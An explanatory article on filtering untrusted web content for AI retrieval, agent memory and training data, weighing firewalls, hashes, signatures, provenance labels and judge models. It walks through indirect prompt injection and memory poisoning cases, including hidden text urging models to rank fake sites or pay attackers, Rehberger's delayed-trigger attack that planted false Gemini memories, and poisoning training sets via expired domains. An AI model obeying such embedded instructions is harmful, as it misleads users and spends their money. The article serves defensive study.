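# Filtering untrusted web content before AI systems retrieve it, remember it or train on it

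## What is filtered, and what is it meant to keep out?

Content filtering for AI systems means checking outside text before a language model reads it, stores it or learns from it. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, take in a lot of text from people whom neither the developer nor the user knows. An assistant fetches web pages to answer a question. An agent, a model that can also take actions such as sending mail or making payments, saves notes for later sessions, some of them from pages it has read. Developers train new models on billions of pages collected from the web. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore get text into what a model reads, stores or learns from.

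A filter is any check that admits, rejects, rewrites or down-ranks a text before a model uses, stores or trains on it. Some filters are lists of blocked sites, some are small statistical classifiers, and some are judge models, which are language models that read a text and return a verdict or a score. Their makers want to keep out worthless text, false text, and text that contains instructions for the model. Much misplaced confidence in filters comes from assuming that a filter built to catch one of these kinds of text also catches the others.

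### How outside text gets in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents when it receives a question and uses them to answer it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes the standard design. An encoder E turns the question q and every document Dᵢ in the collection into lists of numbers. A similarity function σ then scores each document against the question, σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)), and the system passes the k highest-scoring documents to the language model, together with the question and the developer's instructions. The score doesn't measure whether a document is true, so a page written to match a popular question will score well even if its answer is wrong.

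Agent memory consists of notes that an agent saves in one session and reads back in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes by which outside text enters memory. An agent may save something because a text it reads contains an explicit request to save it. It may follow a standing policy from its developer, often a vague one, to keep whatever looks relevant. It may summarize a long conversation when it runs out of room and carry the summary forward. Or it may write up a finished task as a procedure to reuse. In the last three cases, the model decides what to save.

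Training data is the remaining entry point. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each, according to Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Developers discard duplicates and obvious spam, and often score what remains with a quality classifier, a small model usually trained on a larger model's ratings. The pages they keep shape the new model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

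A single page can take all of these routes. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan built an example page for the security company Forcepoint, which calls it a concept and not a full attack. The page is a travel advisory about heavy rain and delayed flights. Near the bottom, in text that browsers don't display, it names a made-up firm, ABC Travel Support, as the official provider of emergency bookings. The program that extracts the page's text keeps both the hidden and the visible lines, so the model receives them all as plain prose.

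Suppose first that an assistant retrieves this page for a traveller with a cancelled flight. The answer may recommend ABC Travel Support. The effect on that user usually ends with the conversation, though the page can still mislead the next person who asks. The operator can undo the damage by dropping the page from the index or blocking the site, and citations in the answer give the user a chance to notice where the claim came from.

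If the agent saves the claim, it can still influence later conversations. In Faizan's scenario, the user asks about a cancelled flight a month later, and the agent recommends the firm from memory, without consulting a web page. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia on this contrast. He says a planted fact can come back weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. Undoing it means finding and deleting the entry, which is easy when the entry is odd and the user thinks to look, but harder when it resembles every other saved preference. Dash and colleagues also found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where an entry came from.

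A developer may also train a model on the page. The finished model contains no separate record of the page that someone could find and delete, and removing the page from the dataset affects only models trained later. The developer can correct a known falsehood with further training or block it in the model's answers, but has to learn of it first. The effect can last as long as the model stays in use. A single page among billions will probably have little effect, though, unless other pages repeat the claim or hardly any others cover the subject.

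### Worthless text, false claims and embedded instructions

Worthless text includes keyword lists, boilerplate, scraped duplicates and machine-written filler. Most of it isn't aimed at AI models, but it takes up space among retrieved documents and costs money to train on. A classifier can recognise much of it from style alone.

A false claim may be well written, specific and on topic, so a filter can't detect the falsehood from the text alone. The filter has to compare the claim with other documents, a trusted record, or whatever the judge model learned in training.

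An embedded instruction is text inside a document that addresses the machine reading it. When a model wrongly follows such text, the result is a prompt injection, which specialists call indirect if the text comes from a page or file rather than from the user. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that many applications are vulnerable because they join the developer's instructions and third-party text into a single passage of natural language, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. Not all embedded instructions are hostile. Google found site owners who used hidden text to ask AI summarisers to add useful context for readers, and others who asked AI crawlers to stay away.

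A fake website found in 2026 combined all of these defects. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* documents a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The operators stuffed the page's title and metadata with search terms, falsely named the real company as its publisher, and hid text near the bottom that instructed language models to rank the site first. A spam filter might flag the search terms, and an injection detector might flag the hidden text. Without them, the page would still be a tidy copy of a financial website with a false claim about who runs it, but nothing in it would trigger either filter.

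The opposite mistake, removing harmless text, is just as common. A security article that quotes an attack contains the same words as the attack. When Google searched the web naively for injection phrases, most of the hits were harmless, and many were research papers or teaching material. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases and got 31,206 matches, of which they confirmed 15,387 as real embedded instructions after review. A filter that matched those phrases would also have removed the other half, which consisted of discussions of the problem and other harmless text.

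Authentication can prove that a page comes from the party it names and that nobody has altered it since. But an honest publisher can be mistaken, and a reputable site can host a hostile comment under a sound article. Verifying a text's origin, checking it for hidden instructions and checking whether its claims are true are therefore separate tasks, and a filter can succeed at one without doing the others.

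### Strong and weak signals

Dash and colleagues sort attacks on memory by how much evidence of the attack appears in the text itself. A strong-signal attack contains a recognisable command. In their example, a web page includes an instruction for the agent to remember, for future sessions, that its user prefers to skip two-factor verification, the extra login step that protects an account when someone steals the password. A classifier can learn to spot such commands because ordinary web pages seldom contain text addressed to the reader's software or instructions about what it should remember.

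A weak-signal attack looks like an ordinary fact. One example is a network administration document that gives re-entering one's password at a certain web address, which belongs to the attacker, as the standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. Genuine IT departments often write similar sentences, and the agent saves this one because it looks like useful office policy. Exposing the attack requires knowing that the organisation does not own the address, and a detector that reads only the sentence lacks that information. The best of the four injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tried off the shelf caught 84% of strong-signal texts and 42.5% of weak-signal ones.

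The strength of the signal depends partly on how the attacker words the text. Forcepoint's travel page gives a strong signal because its hidden lines mention future tasks and what to remember. Without those phrases, the lines would contain only a statement about a booking firm, which would be much harder to detect but also less certain to have any effect. Invented facts reached memory less often than explicit commands did in the more cautious of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested.

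### Filters before storage and filters at use

A crawler or browser tool typically collects text from the open web and saves it in some kind of store, from which it later enters the model's working context. A write-time filter checks text before it enters the store. A read-time filter checks text when the system retrieves it from the store, before it reaches the model.

A write-time filter runs only once per text, so it can be slow, and the text it rejects can't cause problems later. But it can use only what the operator knew at the time. A read-time filter can take account of the user's question and of anything learned since the text was stored, such as the discovery in May that a site which looked sound in March is fraudulent. However, it has to run on every request, while the user waits.

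In June, Microsoft (2026) described the checks that its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot applies to memories. Before the assistant saves anything, classifiers inspect the content for injected instructions and remove any they find. A further check compares each explicit attempt to save a memory with what the user asked for. Microsoft presents these checks as existing protections, but lists re-evaluating each memory for relevance, freshness and tampering at retrieval as a guiding design principle. By contrast, Dash and colleagues report that agents typically save what the model decides to save without a validation step.

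Faizan proposes filling that gap with a risk score. Each saved note would record its source and whether the user had confirmed it. Wording meant to govern future behaviour adds 30 points to the score, an unfamiliar domain or supplier adds another 30, and a contradiction with an existing entry adds 40. Notes about payments, security contacts and similar subjects score higher whatever their source. High-scoring notes wait for the user's confirmation or go into quarantine, and Faizan suggests checking them again at retrieval. The contradiction rule could catch a weak-signal text that names a new official travel provider when the memory already holds another, but it doesn't apply if the attacker's claim is the first on its subject. Faizan illustrates the scheme with a short simulation of the travel page and gives no measured detection rate.

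When content can be filtered depends on where it enters the system. An agent's memory can be filtered both when content is stored and when it is retrieved. So can a company's own document collection, where the operator can inspect files before indexing them and again when a question brings them up. At this second stage, according to Tran and colleagues, a system can make the initial search more robust, demote suspicious documents when it re-ranks the results, or flag corrupted evidence while composing the answer. After a failure, it can also trace the answer back to the document responsible. An assistant that searches the live web may keep no store of its own, and then has to rely on read-time checks and whatever filtering the search engine has already done. Training data has to be filtered before training starts, because there is no stored page left to inspect once training ends.

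### Measuring a filter

A filter might screen 1,000 pages, 100 of which carry a hostile instruction, and reject 80 of those and 45 of the 900 harmless pages. Its true positive rate, the share of bad texts it catches, is 80/100, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of good texts it wrongly rejects, is 45/900, or 5%. Twenty hostile pages get through. If the model follows the instruction on five of them, the attack success rate is 5% if all attempts are counted, or 25% if only those that passed the filter are. Either figure can be reported as the attack success rate, so readers need to know which attempts it counts.

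The share of rejections that are correct also depends on how common hostile pages are. In the example, 80 of the 125 rejections were correct, but hostile pages are far rarer on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed embedded instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, about eight in a million, though a keyword search will have missed some. Out of a million such pages, the same filter would reject roughly six that carry instructions and 50,000 that do not. An agent's own searches may return a higher share of hostile pages, since attackers work to get their pages into the results.

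Studies define a successful attack differently, so readers can't rank defences by comparing figures across studies. Dash and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, appeared in the agent's memory. Their second measure, the retrieval success rate, was the share of those saved entries that influenced a later session. If half of all attempts reach memory and 40% of the saved entries later take effect, the complete attack works 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Khodayari and colleagues instead counted how often a model complied with an instruction on a page it had to summarise, and Zscaler counted the models that made a payment.

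Attack success rates also depend on test conditions. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* cites a well-known memory attack that succeeded more than 70% of the time but adds that, according to a later paper, the figure came from idealised conditions.

### What has turned up outside the laboratory

Embedded instructions now appear regularly on the web, though they are sparse. Khodayari and colleagues scanned Common Crawl and two other sources, and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. About 70% of cases were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. Some 4,000 of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The researchers then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the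 page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Converting a page to plain text evidently removes cues that help a model distinguish page content from orders. Many systems do this conversion routinely, and Forcepoint's scenario depends on it.

Google also found mostly pranks, self-promotion and experiments when it searched Common Crawl, and little of what it found was sophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan left out most social media and relied on known phrases, so it was more likely to catch careless attackers than careful ones.

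Zscaler's discoveries are closer to organised crime. Besides the false DeBank site, the company found a page posing as documentation for a Python software library, which its operators had pushed up the search results. Hidden text and metadata described a payment of $3 by card, or about 0.0012 units of the cryptocurrency ether, as a routine step in getting a software key. Human visitors could see the same request on the page. Ten code repositories from the same source linked to similar sites. It is unclear whether any AI agent has paid. The attacker's wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the amount requested. Amit Banker of Zscaler told the outlet that the amounts may be deliberately low to stay within typical agents' spending limits.

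Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with no real money. Four of 26 models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini, all from 2024 or 2025. On the DeBank copy, the result depended on which other sources the model saw. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it saw the page among sources that excluded the official site, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw the page alone. No model accepted the fake when the genuine site was available for comparison. The test was small, but it fits the difficulty with weak signals, because a good forgery is hard to judge without the original to compare it with.

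Some attacks target the filters themselves. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses", first reported in December 2025. Its page contained hidden text meant to get an AI advertising reviewer to approve an advertisement it should reject. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked against an advertising checker in actual use.

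Attempts to plant memories have come mainly from marketing departments. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in links from 60 days of email traffic. The links usually sat behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asked it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, one of them a security vendor, and ready-made tools for adding such buttons are free to download. Microsoft did not count how many attempts succeeded. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

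The method is crude, but a filter that works by source would have trouble catching it. The planted request arrives in the user's own input box, so a system that treats user input as trusted and web pages as untrusted would trust it. The request can be recognised by its wording, because all the prompts contained phrases about remembering or future conversations, and Microsoft recommends that security teams search their logs for those words. Users can also open the assistant's settings, read what it has saved and delete entries they do not recognise.

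The best-known demonstration of an attack on a deployed memory feature involved no real victim. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, 2025), security researcher Johann Rehberger describes how he planted false memories in Google's assistant Gemini. Gemini generally declined to use its memory tool while processing an untrusted document, so Rehberger's document told it to wait until the user's next ordinary reply. Gemini then treated the request as the user's own. It saved that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth to be flat, and when Rehberger later asked it how old he was, it answered from the false entry.

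Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. That view has some merit, because the user has to open a hostile document and keep talking, and Gemini displays a notice whenever it saves a memory. Rehberger replied that the consequences for an individual user could still be significant, and he recommended that assistants ask for confirmation before saving anything.

Companies that publish real findings often include invented stories alongside them. Microsoft's June account describes what it calls a hypothetical attack, in which hidden text in a shared document lies dormant for days. An unrelated message then triggers a change to the assistant's memory, and the user's schedule begins to leak to an attacker. The story is based on cases that Rehberger and two other researchers reported to Microsoft. The February report opens with a fictional finance chief who commits millions to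 a fictional cloud supplier because of a planted recommendation.

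## What can firewalls, access controls and signatures establish?

Many checks on outside text don't depend on its meaning. A firewall examines network traffic, an access rule checks the account behind a request, and a signature check compares a document with the version its publisher signed. These checks run quickly, and persuasive wording has little effect on them because no model interprets the text. They can establish where a text came from, who put it into a store and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is true.

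### Firewalls and domain lists

A network firewall sits between an organisation's machines and the internet and decides which connections to allow. Administrators write its rules in terms of addresses, protocols and ports, the numbered channels that separate web traffic from mail and other services. An allowed connection shows only that two permitted machines are communicating over a permitted channel. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the firewall usually can't read the pages it lets in. It is still a good way to contain an agent. If the agent's machine can connect to only three company servers, the agent can't directly load a hostile page hosted elsewhere or send data directly to the page's owner.

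An application firewall examines web requests after decryption and compares them with patterns of known attacks, such as database commands typed into a form. *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends such a firewall for web interfaces that accept writes to an agent's memory. Alongside it, a schema check rejects requests with missing fields, the wrong type of data or overlong text. A request that passes both checks is well formed and matches no known attack pattern, but the text it contains can still be false.

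AWS lists three ways into memory besides the public interface: the output of tools such as web search, messages from other agents, and the memory system's summaries of its own records. An agent may save a note about a web page without sending anything through the interface that the firewall protects. When a write happens entirely within the agent's code, AWS suggests validating it there.

Domain lists filter pages by web address. An allowlist lets a crawler or browser tool fetch pages only from approved domains, while a blocklist lets it fetch pages from any domain that hasn't been banned. The tool checks the address against the list just before it fetches the page. Passing an allowlist check proves that the page comes from an approved domain name, but passing a blocklist check proves much less because newly registered domains won't be on the list yet.

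Someone also has to decide which domains belong on the list. This is manageable for a company with twenty suppliers, but not for a crawl of the whole web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) concede that for such crawls "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best".

### Permission to write and to read

The document collection that a RAG system searches, often called a knowledge base, normally has accounts with different rights. Before each write, the database checks whether the account may add or change documents, and before each read, it checks whether the account may see them. A write that passes the check comes from an authorized account, but the person using that account may be mistaken or may have stolen the password.

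Agents complicate this because they usually write to memory through their own account. If an agent reads a hostile page and saves a note from it, the access check allows the write because the account is authorised. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore want the check to cover the source of the text as well. For every entry m, they require a known source, src(m), and a passed authorisation check, auth(src(m), m, t) = 1, at the time t of the write. Under a suitable policy, this could prevent a web page from entering memory as though the user had endorsed it. They add that an agent still has to check the factual basis of a stored value before acting on it.

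Restrictions on reading mainly protect privacy, but they also limit how far a planted note can spread. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users in which a shared store returned one user's notes to another. They could prevent this by splitting the store, filtering by owner during the search, or checking who owned the results before the model received them.

### Expired domains and what hashes can fix

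An approved web address can change owners without anyone updating the list. Carlini and colleagues studied this problem in ten image datasets used for training. Most of them list web addresses and captions instead of including the images, because storing and redistributing the images would be expensive and would raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the images from those addresses. If a domain's owner stops paying to renew it, somebody else can register it and serve a different image at the old address, which the dataset still pairs with the original caption.

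In 2022, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each dataset were on expired domains, and older datasets generally had more of them. By buying expired domains for $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, domains costing less than $1,000 accounted for 0.1% of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year.

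The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, answering each with a "not found" error. They received about 15 million requests a month. Over six months, they identified more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. To estimate the damage, they trained a model on LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of their trials. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. The experiment concerned models trained on images with captions, so its success rate doesn't transfer to text, but an old web address doesn't guarantee who wrote a page either.

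The researchers propose checking each item against a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whatever the file's length. Changing a single character gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The dataset's maintainer computes hᵢ = H(xᵢ) when first collecting item xᵢ and publishes the hash with the item's address. The downloader later fetches some content xᵢ′, computes H(xᵢ′) and discards the content unless the two hashes match. A match proves that the downloader has exactly what the maintainer collected, including any falsehoods in it.

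A hash can reveal a swapped image only if it covers the image itself and someone checks it. LAION-5B came with hashes of only the addresses and captions. Two older datasets had image hashes, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets were updated with SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three large datasets published after the study first appeared came without hashes.

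Checking hashes also rejects a lot of harmless material. The team had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. Very few of the changes can have been hostile, because the researchers searched for domains that had changed both owners and images and found only one, whose new owner was serving advertisements. Ordinary resizing or re-encoding changes an image's hash. Perceptual hashes still match after such edits, but an attacker can craft a different image that also matches.

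Web text has the same problem, because publishers correct errors, update prices and rotate the advertisements around an article. Hashing only the article's text would avoid some false alarms, but it would still reject a genuine correction, even though an assistant should use the corrected version. Hashes therefore suit a fixed training set or an archived document better than a page that a system fetches for current information.

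### Signing a document and checking it

A digital signature lets a publisher vouch for each new version, so a legitimate change no longer looks like tampering. Suppose an airline publishes a notice, d, with a phone number for rebooking cancelled flights. The airline keeps its private key, k, secret and lets anyone have the matching public key. A certificate authority, a company that verifies identities, has issued a certificate linking the public key to the airline's name. The airline's software computes the notice's hash, H(d), and signs it with the private key to produce the signature σ = Sign(H(d), k). It attaches σ and the certificate to the notice, ideally with a timestamp from an independent service.

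A travel company's ingestion program later collects the notice for its knowledge base. The program first checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on its trust list and was valid and unrevoked when the airline signed. It then computes the hash of the text it received and uses the public key to check that σ matches that hash. If all the checks pass, it stores the notice with the airline's name as signer.

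Suppose someone copies the notice to another site and changes the phone number. The altered text d′ has a different hash, so the airline's signature no longer matches. The copier can't produce a new signature in the airline's name without the airline's private key, so the program rejects the copy. But the copier could also remove the signature, or sign the altered notice with another key under another name. A program that accepts unsigned pages, or any valid signature, would accept these versions. To reject them, it has to require that rebooking numbers come with a signature from the airline concerned.

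The best-known standard for signing media is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. A credential is a signed record containing statements about a file's history, such as who created it and which tools edited it, and a hash that ties those statements to the file. Validation checks whether this information is well formed, untampered and signed by a party on a trust list, but not whether it is true (C2PA, 2025). The news-industry standards body IPTC likewise maintains a list of verified news publishers but does not assess the quality or truth of what they publish (IPTC, 2026).

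A signature cannot even prove who wrote a document. In an example from *Witnessd* (2026), Alice signs a document with her private key. Anyone can verify that the holder of her key vouched for the text, but she may have generated it with a language model.

The airline's signature also stops protecting the notice once the knowledge base has processed it. A RAG system typically splits a document into passages and converts each into a list of numbers for searching, and the signature on the original doesn't cover the passages or the lists. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signing the lists too, which currently have no provenance protection. For agent memory, *MutMem* (2026) describes a system that repeats the check at read time. It verifies each entry's signature, hash, certificate and revocation status, and releases the entry to the agent only if every check passes.

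### Signed text and signed prompts in use

C2PA began with images and video. Version 2.3 of its standard, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, extended credentials to plain text files. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes a software library that implements the three methods in version 2.4 for embedding credentials in text. One puts the credential in a web page's code, another puts it in a comment block, and the third encodes it in invisible characters within the text, so that it survives copying and pasting.

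Specialists in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, have objected to the invisible characters. Constable and Hadley (2026) argue in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the scheme violates the standard by misusing variation selectors, which are characters meant for choosing between forms of a letter or symbol. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) propose in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software should display such misplaced characters as a visible error symbol, because attackers can use them to hide instructions from readers. A prompt injection filter that strips invisible characters for the same reason would also remove the credential.

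Credentials are still rare even on images, so a crawler that accepted only signed content would reject almost everything. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that figure doesn't measure how many published files carry credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that by July 2026, IPTC had checked 6,845 images from news sites and found credentials on 15 of them, or 0.22%. Thirteen were valid, one image had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired. The signers were OpenAI, Adobe, Canva and IPTC itself, so none of the 15 carried a news publisher's own signature.

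Wider use of provenance labels could make an honest publisher's mistakes more convincing. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. The labels made the images seem more credible and raised trust in the news source, which is a reasonable response to learning who stands behind a picture.

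Some developers apply signatures inside the agent instead. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) sign every instruction that an agent derives from the user's request, together with a policy and a link to its parent instruction. A derived instruction may use only resources that its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow: A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation). An instruction derived under the influence of a hostile page therefore can't gain rights that the original request lacked. Rajagopalan and Rao also record each update to the agent's working state in a chain of hashes, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain.

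Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system caught every attack in a test set covering six categories, with no false positives. But their guarantees concern permissions and tampering. If a search tool returns a page with a false claim, the chain preserves that claim. They built the system on the commercial platform of Rajagopalan's employer, MACAW Security, and give no figures for how many organisations use it. *A2AS* (2025) describes a simpler scheme in which software attaches a hash to each prompt and checks it before the model reads the text. Developers decide what happens to a prompt that fails the check.

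### Labels that follow a text into storage

A provenance label is a note that software attaches to text entering a system, recording the text's source and often a level of trust. The program around the model assigns the label, because a model that has just read a hostile page can't be relied on to do so. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies the idea to robots, gives the example of a destination that a robot reads through its camera. The destination gets the label "camera" however clear and reasonable the text looks. The label records only where the destination entered the system, not whether it is correct.

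The label has to stay attached when the agent combines texts. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives each value a set of sources O and a trust level τ. Combining two values gives the sources O₁ ∪ O₂ and the trust level min(τ₁, τ₂). If an agent summarises a user's message together with a web page, the summary lists both as sources and gets the page's lower trust level. Only an explicit, recorded check can raise the trust level.

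Labels are most easily lost in storage. An agent might read a web page, write a note in its own words and later treat the note as its own knowledge. To prevent this, *Kairos* (2026) makes everything the agent writes inherit the labels of everything it had already read. This is safe but imprecise, since one visit to an untrusted page can also lower the trust of unrelated notes. The alternative is to compare the output with the inputs and label only what seems to derive from them. *AGATE* (2026), which examines 153 records of attack chains, identifies two difficulties with such checks: rewritten values no longer match their source, and legitimate tasks often reuse outside content.

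Source labels in agents appear mostly in research so far. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to 1976 work on secure information flow and lists several recent systems for language models. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), which designs labels for agents that run continuously, claims no production deployment. Dash and colleagues' finding that current agents lack a robust way to track where a memory came from also suggests that such labels are not yet common in practice.

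### A false comment that passes every check

Suppose a camera shop runs an assistant that answers customers from a knowledge base of manufacturers' web pages. On one manufacturer's genuine support site, a visitor comments under an article that a camera is waterproof to 30 metres. The true limit is 10 metres, but the article doesn't mention the limit. The site signs its published pages, including the comments, and the shop's crawler collects the page with the false comment.

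| Check | Who makes it, and when | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Network firewall | The shop's network, when the crawler connects | An encrypted connection to a permitted address |
| Domain allowlist | The crawler, before it fetches the page | The manufacturer's real domain |
| Application firewall | The knowledge base's web interface, when the crawler submits the page | A well-formed request with no attack pattern |
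| Write permission | The database, before it saves the page | An account that may add pages |
| Hash | The ingestion program, on arrival | The same bytes that the site published |
| Signature | The ingestion program, on arrival | A valid signature from the manufacturer |
| Provenance label | The database at storage, the assistant at retrieval | An accurate record of the site and date |

Every result in the table is correct. The manufacturer published the page and nobody has altered it since, but no one at the company wrote or checked the comment. Because the signature covers the whole page, the assistant may present 30 metres as the manufacturer's own figure and link to the page as evidence.

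A more detailed label could show that an unverified visitor wrote the comment. The site would have to identify comments in its code, and the program that extracts the text would have to keep that information. The shop could then exclude comments or give them less weight. The shop still wouldn't know that this comment was false, and the one below it, also from an unverified visitor, might contain the right answer.

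Wikipedia has this problem on a much larger scale. Anyone can edit it, and volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but AI developers usually train on periodic snapshots instead of the live site. A false edit that is present when the snapshot program copies an article stays in that snapshot even after volunteers correct the page. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot, though they made no edits themselves and expected rate limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. A hash would not help, because the altered article is the official copy. The researchers suggest delaying each snapshot's release so that it can include trusted moderators' corrections. They estimate that giving people a day to review the text, instead of five minutes, would raise the share of vandalism caught from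 50% to 90%.

### Why defenders still want to know the origin

Checking a document's origin reduces the number of people who can attack, although none of these checks detects a falsehood. If a knowledge base accepts only documents signed by twelve suppliers, an outsider has to steal a key, corrupt an employee or deceive a supplier. This is probably the most useful protection for a company's own document collection. It does much less for an assistant that searches the open web, where most pages are unsigned and the answer to an unusual question may exist only on a stranger's blog.

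When an operator learns that a claim is false, they can also use origin records to find the account or site that supplied it, withdraw that source's access and delete its other contributions. A detector can use the same records to flag several new accounts writing similar claims within an hour.

Deleting text is harder once an agent has blended it into its summaries. Lin and colleagues describe a system called LinEra, in which deleting a source also makes every memory derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73% of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, and its score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. An agent can therefore remove everything derived from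 a source without losing much else only if each of its notes draws on just a few sources.

Perhaps the strongest argument is that a system can let doubtful text inform an answer without letting it authorise an action. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) ranks memories by source, from unknown and external text at the bottom to facts the user has confirmed and system settings at the top. A high-risk action needs support from a sufficiently trusted memory, and a summary of mixed sources is trusted only as much as its least trusted part. Under this rule, an agent that had read the planted travel page naming ABC Travel Support as the official provider of emergency bookings could still tell the user that a website recommends the firm. However plausible the page's wording, the agent could not pay the firm on that basis until the user had confirmed the payee. This is valuable against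 weak-signal attacks because the filter doesn't need to recognise the claim as false.

The protection covers only the agent's actions, so a user who believes the recommendation can still phone the firm and pay it directly. Outside text can also do damage within a permitted action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses agents in which a model without access to tools processes the untrusted data. In such an agent, an instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't cause an email to be sent to a new recipient, but it can change the text of the email the user asked for.

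Operators could also give untrusted sources less weight in answers. Lin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past the content filters. Penalizing untrusted sources more heavily recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it could also exclude legitimate evidence from those sources.

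## How does a judge model decide what to admit?

Checks on a text's origin ignore its wording, so a false comment on a genuine page passes all of them. Filters that examine the wording range from lists of forbidden phrases to judge models. Unlike a phrase list, a judge model can consider context, such as whether a sentence about passwords fits the document around it. But it is slow, and the operator has to specify what it should look for.

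### Cheap checks first

A typical screening pipeline starts with fixed rules, which take the least compute, and passes on only the texts that the rules can't classify. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on what agents save, includes a keyword filter built from regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The filter checks each note for overt injection phrases and unconditional commands before the agent stores it. A rule always gives the same result for the same text, and the operator can see exactly why it flagged something.

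The next filter is a small classifier. Developers train it on thousands of texts labelled harmless or hostile, and it learns to score new texts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (hostile). It can recognise commands in wording that the rules don't cover. The pipeline admits texts with very low scores, rejects those with very high scores and sends the rest to a judge model.

The main reason for this order is speed. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured about 15 milliseconds per text for their classifier and 7,900 milliseconds for GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, on the same task. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives roughly two seconds for a judge call and 1.3 microseconds for a fixed check on whether a memory may authorise an action. At two seconds each, judging 1,000 pages one after another would take 33 minutes, while judging only the 50 most doubtful would take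 less than two minutes.

The drawback is that the judge never checks a text that the classifier confidently admits. For example, a version of the ABC Travel Support page without its phrases about future tasks might score near zero and so never reach the judge, the only stage that might detect that a weather advisory has no reason to name an official travel agency. An operator can reduce this risk by sending every note about payments or logins to the judge, whatever its score.

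### What the judge reads and returns

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) writes a judgment as R = P_θ(X, C). X is the text or texts to judge, and C is the context, which can include instructions, criteria and worked examples. P_θ is the language model with weights θ. The result R can be a score, a label, a ranking or a written explanation.

A filter normally needs to judge each text separately, so that a page isn't accepted just because the one next to it is worse. The judge in *MemForm* receives up to four notes per call, with an instruction to assess each one independently. For each note, it returns a decision to admit or reject, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief reason.

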